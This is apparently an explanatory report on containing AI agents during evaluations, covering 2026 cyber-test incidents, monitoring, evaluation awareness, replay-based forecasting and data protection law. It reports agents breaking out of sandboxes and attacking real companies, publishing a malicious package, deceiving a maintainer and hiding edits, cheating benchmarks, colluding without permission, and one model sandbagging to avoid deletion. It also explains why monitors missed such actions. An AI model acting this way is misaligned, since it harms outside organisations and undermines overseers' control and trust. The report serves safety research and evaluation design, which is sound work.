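OpenAI's plan, also from August, is for its own research infrastructure and covers network and access protections across all research, several layers of confinement, regular automated security testing, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a centralised response to incidents. One of the report's lessons is that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. For example, the package mirror supplied software, formed part of the network boundary and carried the agents' messages, so one compromised server weakened several protections at once.

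### Extra controls for protected data

These measures limit what the agent can do to the outside world. Protected data needs further controls because it can leave a sealed sandbox through routes that the evaluators set up themselves.

The largest of these is the connection to the model. When an agent opens an email in the simulated company, the harness sends the text to the model so that it can choose its next step. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives a copy of the email. A monitor that uses a different company's model sends a copy to that company too, and a rented cloud sandbox puts another on the cloud company's servers. Evaluators who use real mailboxes should list every company that receives a copy and find out how long each one keeps it. Running the model, the monitor and the sandbox on the same controlled machines avoids most of these transfers.

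The original data should stay in separate, encrypted storage that the sandbox cannot reach. For each run, the harness copies over only the files that the task needs. If the agent has to search three mailboxes, the harness copies only those three. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not from the agent, which has to read the files in plain text. This is still true with confidential computing, which also protects data in a computer's memory.

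Named staff should get access through individual accounts rather than a shared password, so that the logs record who opened which file. Permanent access is riskier than access that ends with the project. In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data. Its evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure that cannot reach that data.

Real mailboxes and shared folders often contain working passwords, because employees send them to one another. Evaluators should search for these passwords and replace them before a run. A sealed network would stop an agent from using a real password during the test, but the password would still appear in the transcript.

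The sandbox should also exclude details about the evaluators, such as staff usernames, project names and old log files. In an experiment from April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox and took precautions to hide the institute's identity. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI also warned that an agent could include sensitive information in its requests to outside services, either through its own reasoning or because of hidden instructions in something it had read.

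Everything that leaves the test environment should go through one exit point, where it is checked. *Sandboxing Agent Code* recommends a single output folder that someone reviews, and treats every file in it as untrusted until it has passed a scan. For protected data, the scan should look for names, account numbers and long passages that match the source material, as well as harmful code. Evaluators can also add records of a few invented people to the data and search all outputs for their names. Finding one reveals a leak without exposing a real person. Secure processing environments, where researchers already analyse health records, also release only checked results.

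How long to keep transcripts is the hardest of these decisions. Deleting them early protects the people whose data they contain, but Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past runs, some months old. If it had deleted the transcripts after thirty days, it would probably have missed the earliest cases, and the affected company might never have known. A sensible compromise is to keep full transcripts under restricted access until a fixed date, and a version without names or long quotations for longer. Deletion should be suspended while a run is under investigation.

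### A checklist before each run

Anthropic requires a check of the network configuration before every evaluation, because settings may have changed since the last one. The list below adds checks for the other controls. Most are quick tests rather than questions about what someone intended. The run should not start until every item passes.

1. **Scope:** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and gives the limits as instructions.
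2. **Solvability:** A member of staff has completed the task, or confirmed that each file and machine it needs is available.
3. **Network:** From inside the sandbox, attempts to reach an outside website and the organisation's internal systems all fail. Any exception is on a written list.
4. **Connected services:** For every server the sandbox can reach, somebody has checked whether that server has an outside connection of its own.
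5. **Credentials:** A search of the sandbox finds no real passwords, API keys or staff details.
6. **Separation:** A file created in one run is not visible from another, including through shared servers.
7. **Monitoring:** A harmless action outside the scope triggers the monitor, which blocks it, ends the run and alerts a person.
8. **Shutdown:** The person on duty has stopped a practice run, and does not need anyone's approval to stop a real one.
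9. **Protected data:** Only the necessary files are present, the legal basis or permission for using them is on record, and the evaluators know every company that will receive a copy.
10. **Deletion:** The machines from a practice run are gone, and the data and transcripts have a deletion date and a person responsible for it.

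## How does isolation limit harm, and when has it failed?

An agent can harm someone outside its test environment only if it attempts a harmful action, a path out is open, and nothing stops the action in time. Isolation closes the path. Training and clear instructions make the attempt less likely, and monitoring can stop the action before it does harm.

In 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed cyber tests in which agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately left a route out of its test environment open, Anthropic did not know that its environment had an open route, and OpenAI's agents opened one themselves.

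### A rough estimate of the risk

The expected number of harmful runs in a series of tests is

E = N × p × q

where N is the number of runs, p is the chance that a path out is open, and q is the chance that an agent acts outside the scope of the test when it has such a path.

Suppose a provider carries out 10,000 runs, and 1% of them, or 100, have an unintended internet connection. In AISI's July exercise, every agent had internet access, and agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). At that rate, the provider should expect about 8 harmful runs (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.082). If a live monitor stops nine out of ten of these actions before they take effect, the expected number falls to about 0.8.

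An error rate of 1% is therefore not very reassuring to anyone who runs thousands of tests. But the 8.2% is specific to this exercise, and the rate varied greatly between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with five other models. At these rates, the same 100 open runs would produce about 21, 3 or 0 harmful runs, respectively.

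The set-up probably raised the rate too. AISI ran the agents without cyber filters and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. One agent also left public instructions that agents in later runs found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

Anthropic's first review found a much lower rate of 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two figures are not directly comparable because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic reviewed runs in which its models *could* have obtained it.

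The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm is likely to be spread, because a configuration error usually affects every run of an evaluation. If the 10,000 runs all belong to one evaluation with a 1% chance of being misconfigured, there is a 99% chance of no harmful runs and a 1% chance of about 820. The average is still about 8, but the provider would probably see nothing wrong for years and then have hundreds of harmful runs at once.

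The formula also treats p as a property of the environment, but p depends partly on the model being tested. A capable enough agent can find a path that the evaluators thought they had closed, so p rises as models improve, even if nobody changes the configuration.

### Internet access by design: AISI

In AISI's exercise, whether harm occurred depended on how the agents behaved and whether anyone stopped them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

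The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people, and one suspicious recipient opened the code only in their own secure environment. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Some had a limited effect in contained circumstances, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The people who prevented the damage were members of the public who had not agreed to take part in a test.

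AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### Internet access by mistake: Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents all took place in environments built by one outside partner, Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The incidents occurred in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

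Anthropic considered the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most damaging of the three it disclosed in July. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

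Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's security systems removed it. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's live database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, but ordinary developers could also have downloaded the package.

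The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed a group of transcripts that included this incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts for review by a Claude model, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

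This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but automated reviewers have weaknesses. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### A permitted service as the way out: OpenAI

OpenAI's agents got out through the package mirror. They had already done this during training in late May. An internal team noticed some of that activity at the time, but the leaders who handled the mirror's breakdown in early July did not know how significant it was. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

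The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack, although they recognised that it was out of scope.

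According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content lost was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. The agents also read some operational metadata about search queries.

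The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and notify law enforcement. Schneier asks why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet.

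Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen material in someone else's account on another service. They gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI, although the company says its own customers' data was unaffected.

The attacks did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many had already worked out the right answer from code published online. They kept attacking because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

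### How long discovery took

| Test | Unauthorised activity began | Discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team, from unusual data transfers |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, in the earliest case | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators |
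| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | Within days, by Hugging Face; 19–20 July, by OpenAI | Hugging Face's AI-assisted security monitoring; later, OpenAI's own |

AISI contained its incident about an hour after the alert, partly because its security team was monitoring the network, although nobody was watching the test itself. Anthropic made its discoveries only because someone decided to reread old transcripts. Until then, the affected companies had no particular reason to change the stolen passwords.

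Developers cannot rely on victims to alert them to an attack. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Hugging Face noticed that it was being attacked but could not tell whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI three days later, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

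Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack with commercial AI models, because their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It instead used an openly downloadable model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because the company improved it using what it had learned from the incident.

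### Operational failure or model behaviour?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", mainly blaming the set-up of the test rather than the models' conduct. It had some good arguments for this view. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they were offline, and the exercise instructed them to attack something. A realistic target is also weak evidence that the target is real, because well-made exercises contain realistic targets. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

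By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and its models. In September it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour. Their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and they were reckless, in that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote.

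The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. The investigators showed the outputs that the model had received from its tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

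In another experiment, the investigators restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs of a real network, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of restarts, much as before. The model abandoned the original plan in every restart only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of restarts.

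Reminders of the permitted scope worked, but their effect weakened within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that an instruction given at the start of a thirty-hour run may be weak protection by the end.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when the investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that the internal research model stopped its attack, but the model carried on attacking in most restarts, so it may have stopped by luck.

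These experiments are limited because restarted runs with simulated replies don't exactly reproduce the original events, and because AI graders classified many of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and the main findings on Mythos 5 are comparisons. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

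The September account is better supported, but it mostly adds to the July account rather than replacing it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two accounts can both be true because the harm required both an open path and the model's behaviour. The choice of explanation matters more for preventing future incidents, because a company that sees only an operational failure will fix the connection and keep using the same model, which may behave the same way in the next test.

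In OpenAI's case the two causes are even harder to separate, because the agents' behaviour created the opening. OpenAI blames both that behaviour and its own failure to apply monitoring that it already used elsewhere. The behaviour included cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Training had rewarded some of this. In one task, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high score.

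The design of the test also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. OpenAI later built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior, since some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

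Newer models seem safer, but not yet safe enough to test without containment. In a simulation modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary tests are probably lower, because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke this behaviour. The models were also right when they wrote that the environment was fake.

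### Should evaluators disconnect their tests completely?

Full disconnection would have prevented AISI's incident. It would also have prevented Anthropic's if someone had checked that the disconnection worked. To prevent OpenAI's, it would have had to cut off the package mirror too. After the incident, OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the environment and later removed the mirror.

The main objection to isolation is that a disconnected test can hide what a model can do. An agent that cannot download a tool may fail at an attack it would manage easily in real life. If the provider then releases the model with weak safeguards, the model could harm far more people than it would in a badly contained test.

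This objection is serious, but the 2026 cases do not show how much of a model's ability an offline test would miss. AISI's exercise compared two different cyber ranges, not the same range with and without internet access. Internet access can also spoil a measurement. Once OpenAI's agents were online, they could look up how the benchmark worked and derive answers without solving the tasks. A high score might then reflect a model's ability to cheat more than its skill at finding software flaws.

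The case for a connection is therefore weak when an agent only needs software that the evaluators could supply beforehand. It is stronger when live outside services are essential to what the evaluators want to study. A sensible approach is to run the test without a connection first. Evaluators should add one only if the result leaves an important decision open and they have already shown that they can stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI has moved in this direction and now requires a justification for internet access, which it previously allowed by default in its cyber ranges.

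### Harms that isolation does not address

A sandbox protects outsiders only while the model is inside it. After release, customers may connect the model to real mailboxes, bank accounts and company networks, and some will try to misuse it. Protection then depends on the safeguards that evaluators remove for capability tests. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it themselves can leave out such filters.

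Isolating an evaluation also doesn't prevent harm during training or everyday use inside the company. OpenAI's agents first got online during training, weeks before the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber tests and also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Evaluators can also cause harm by publishing test material. A detailed transcript may help an attacker or expose the people and companies that appear in it. Anthropic released the transcript of the malicious package for others to study, but in July it held back the rest to protect the organisations affected. Publishing a benchmark can also let later models find the answers, as OpenAI's agents did.

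Isolation does not keep people's data private from the evaluators. If a test uses an employee's real emails, the staff who review the transcripts can read those emails, no matter how well the network is sealed.

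## How well does an isolated test predict live behaviour?

A sealed test can show that a model can do something harmful, but it is much worse at showing how often the model will do it in everyday use. The sandbox lacks tools and information that the model would normally have, and the evaluators have to invent the people and organisations it deals with. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Real data can make tests of behaviour more accurate, but it improves tests of ability much less.

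### Tests of ability

If an agent without internet access breaks into a mock company's network, it has the skill to break into a similar network. A failure is less informative, since the agent might have succeeded with help from the internet. A sealed capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

Suppose an agent solves 6 of 20 hacking challenges, and the transcripts show that 5 of its 14 failures happened because a tool was missing. The evaluators can report that the agent solves at least 6, then add the missing tools and rerun those 5 challenges.

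A model can also deliberately lower its own score. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

The lower bound is unreliable if the test is easier than real life. A mock network may have no security staff to notice an attack, or the model may be able to find the answers. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model with web access recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Sealing a test prevents this, although the model may still remember answers from its training data.

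### Tests of behaviour

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, evaluators might record whether an agent stops when it encounters a warning not to change a customer database. The model could behave better or worse in live use, so the result is not a lower bound.

Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk on work at the testing company Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating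 rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar live situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective changed them substantially in the opposite direction. A model that treats a safety test as a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

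The results of the two experiments may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Evaluators should therefore record both whether a model suspects it is being tested and what it thinks the test is for.

Bad behaviour in a sealed test is still evidence of a problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends taking such behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning describes the people as simulated. However, the result shows what a model is willing to do under certain conditions, and the model may do it more or less often in live use than in the simulation.

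Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, partly because no set of tests covers every situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the conduct behind its 2026 incidents. The company had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its tests now include one, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

### How often do models suspect a test?

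Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one test. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that, in the same study, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is or acting differently. Studies also measure test awareness in different ways. Anthropic uses readings of a model's internal activity in its automated audits, and counts the transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reports how often this happens but not how much behaviour changes, or in which direction. Apollo Research counts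 models' statements of awareness, according to the news outlet Forkast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test.

| Model | Setting | What the evaluators counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | One pre-release test at AISI | Runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated | 96% | AISI |
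| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | Transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | The same | 36% | cheema |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research's tests | Samples in which the model stated its awareness | 16% | Forkast |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's tests | Evaluations the model correctly identified | 80% | IAPS |
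| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's tests | Interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness | 2.3% | IAPS |
| GPT-5.2 | Conventional tests at OpenAI | Transcripts that a fresh copy classified as tests | 98.9–100% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | Transcripts that a fresh copy classified as tests | 5.4% | Williams and colleagues |

These percentages do not form a ranking, because they depend heavily on the measure used. The two figures for Opus 4.6 differ because the model could identify most evaluations but rarely stated that it was being evaluated. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore not very reassuring.

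The rate at which a model suspects it is being tested is more informative when compared with the rate in live use. A model that suspects a test equally often in both settings might behave the same way in both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes this comparison using records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. It separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An odd task would probably arouse suspicion in live use too, so the test could still be representative, but a fake-looking file system is a flaw in the test.

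### Replaying past conversations

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by starting from what users really asked. Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply, which no user saw. Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT to compare broadband prices and then to calculate the yearly cost. The method works as follows:

1. **Select permitted conversations.** OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Whether this permission makes the reuse lawful is a separate question under data protection law.
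2. **Remove identifying details.** Software removes account identifiers and identifiable information before any evaluation uses the text.
3. **Cut the conversation.** A program picks one of the user's messages at random, here the question about the yearly cost. It keeps everything up to that message and removes the old model's answer and all that followed.
4. **Let the new model answer.** If the model tries to use a tool, such as a web search or a command line, the evaluators can have another model write a plausible result instead of letting it act on a live system.
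5. **Grade the answer.** A grading model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of bad answers is the forecast for live use.

After release, the provider applies the same graders to live conversations and checks the forecast.

The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. The fresh copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised conventional tests largely from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rate in replays was within 2.6 times the rate in live conversations.

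The method has the new model write only one reply, so the test does not show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI researchers introduced "production evaluations" in December 2025. The July 2026 study by Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

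When the live rate of harmful content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the usual tests. This is a clear advantage, though from a small sample. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the live ones.

For GPT-5.4, replay did only slightly better than a forecast that assumed nothing would change since the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had barely changed. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, replay was more accurate for 8. Replay therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a provider cannot know beforehand whether it will.

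The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The rate predicted from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was probably a mismatch between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The audit did better on an earlier model, GPT-5.1. It was applied to replays of that release only afterwards, but it would have found calculator hacking before the public did.

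Only the first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts was registered before the model's release. The team then improved the method and registered new forecasts about six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the live results used to check them. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made the replays look better than they were.

Rare failures are difficult to find at any of these sample sizes. If a failure occurs in a fraction r of conversations, the chance that n replays contain at least one is

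P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A million replayed conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Even if 1.3 million replays contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 430,000, using the 95% upper limit of 3/n, where n is the number of replays. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 230 failures a day. This limit assumes that the graders catch every failure in the replays.

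### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because each action can change what happens next. If a new model edits a different file than the old model did, the old record no longer shows how the program would respond. Letting the new model work on the live system would risk the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the tools. The simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all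 of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Read-only access makes the test less isolated, because even a read-only request can carry private text out of the environment. Each aid the researchers tested improved realism on its own, so evaluators working with protected data should try the other aids before read-only access.

### A leakage test with invented data

An international network of AI safety institutes and government offices has tested whether agents leak sensitive information, and it did so without using anyone's real files (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the part on leakage and fraud, which tested two models as agents in nine languages. The 79 leakage tasks came from public benchmarks, and some needed rewriting so that an agent would act instead of just giving advice.

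The tasks created three kinds of risk. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could handle carelessly. For example, a user might ask the agent to post messages from a file when one message contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask the user first.

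All the tools were synthetic. An email tool, for instance, can return a confirmation without sending an email. The organisers accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on real people. They also wrote the tools' responses by hand because a language model might have responded differently each time, making the languages harder to compare.

Human reviewers decided whether each run passed, with the judgements of two other models for reference. If the request was harmless, an agent failed if it leaked the password or refused the whole task. In the careless-handling tasks, it could also fail because it could not use the tools. A pass rate of 70% would therefore not mean that 30% of runs leaked information. Calculating the leak rate would require the reviewers' more detailed labels.

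The exercise suits its stated purpose, which was more to improve testing methods than to measure particular models. Invented data is enough to check whether an agent recognises a password or obeys a hidden instruction. It is much less useful for estimating how many leaks a company should expect, because the number depends on what employees keep in their files and how they phrase requests.

### Synthetic, public and real data

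Public records of real use are a middle option between invented and private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their replays with WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They used 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

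Similar data now exists for coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. About 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and a similar share contained severe misstatements of success. However, nobody has yet shown that replaying public agent sessions predicts live behaviour as well as WildChat does for chat.

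| Data | Realism | Coverage of rare cases | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Lowest; the format often reveals the test | Good for dangers that evaluators can think of, since they can write as many cases as they need | Lowest, if no real details get in |
| Public | Real requests, but they may be old or come from unusual users | Limited to what the dataset contains | Moderate; contributors may have agreed to publication, but the people they mention may not have |
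| De-identified real | Highest, if recent and from the same product | Good for unforeseen problems in ordinary use, poor for very rare ones | Highest; the content may identify someone even without a name |

Synthetic tests improve when evaluators base them on real failures. OpenAI built tests from incidents with a long-running agent and found that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in live use. To build such a test, evaluators need to know how the agent failed, but they do not necessarily need the private files involved. For example, they can recreate an agent's misuse of a password with an invented password.

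### When to ask for real data

Real data adds little to most tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators can use an invented company to test whether an agent can steal a file, and they wouldn't learn much more by using real employees' emails, which would compromise people's privacy. Real data is also a poor way to look for catastrophic failures that may occur once in 10 million conversations, because finding one would take an enormous sample. Evaluators should deliberately create situations that could cause such failures.

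The case for using private conversations is much stronger when evaluators need to know how often ordinary use goes wrong. Even then, public data may be accurate enough. If a provider would release a chatbot whether a fault affected 10 or 25 replies per 100,000, the extra precision of private conversations would not change its decision, but it might if the provider's limit were 15. OpenAI notes that laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators, so these evaluators usually have to rely on public data.

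For agents that handle email or company files, a small comparison can show whether more real data is worth requesting. Suppose an agent leaks information in 4 of 200 tasks with invented mailboxes, and in 18 of 200 similar tasks with real ones. The invented mailboxes are then missing something important, which the evaluators should identify and add. They should request a larger real sample only if they cannot reproduce the difference with invented data and the true rate would affect the decision to release the agent.

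## What personal data may a test use under data protection law?

The GDPR lets a provider test a model on real people's data if it has a legal basis, needs the data for the test and limits the risks to those people. A sealed environment reduces the risks but does not supply the legal basis. The provider also needs an exception to use health data or other sensitive data, and few of the exceptions suit a safety test.

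Suppose a provider wants to test its next chatbot model before release. It plans to copy 10,000 past conversations into a sandbox, have the new model write a reply in each, and count the harmful replies. About 700 of the conversations mention someone's health. One user asked how to tell an employer about depression, and another described their mother's dementia. The provider offers its chatbot to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies even if its offices and servers are elsewhere.

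### Who is responsible for the copy?

Every step of this plan is processing, sealed environment or not. Even software that removes names has to read them first.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar copy in *Case C-77/21* (2022). After a technical fault in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television company Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a separate test database, according to the legal publisher Lexxion. In September 2019 an ethical hacker used this database to access the data of about 322,000 customers and told the company. Digi reported the breach, and the Hungarian data protection authority fined it. The Court applied the GDPR's rules on purpose and storage to the test database, although Digi had made it only for internal use.

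The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. In the worked case, the provider is the controller. If it hires a testing company to run a test the provider designed, the company is a processor. The two need a contract that requires the company to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, use subcontractors only with permission, and delete or return the data at the end.

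A testing company that keeps the transcripts for its own research becomes a controller for that research and needs its own legal basis. A public institute that decides for itself what to test will usually be a controller too. If the provider and the institute design the test together, they may be joint controllers, who must agree which of them handles each duty.

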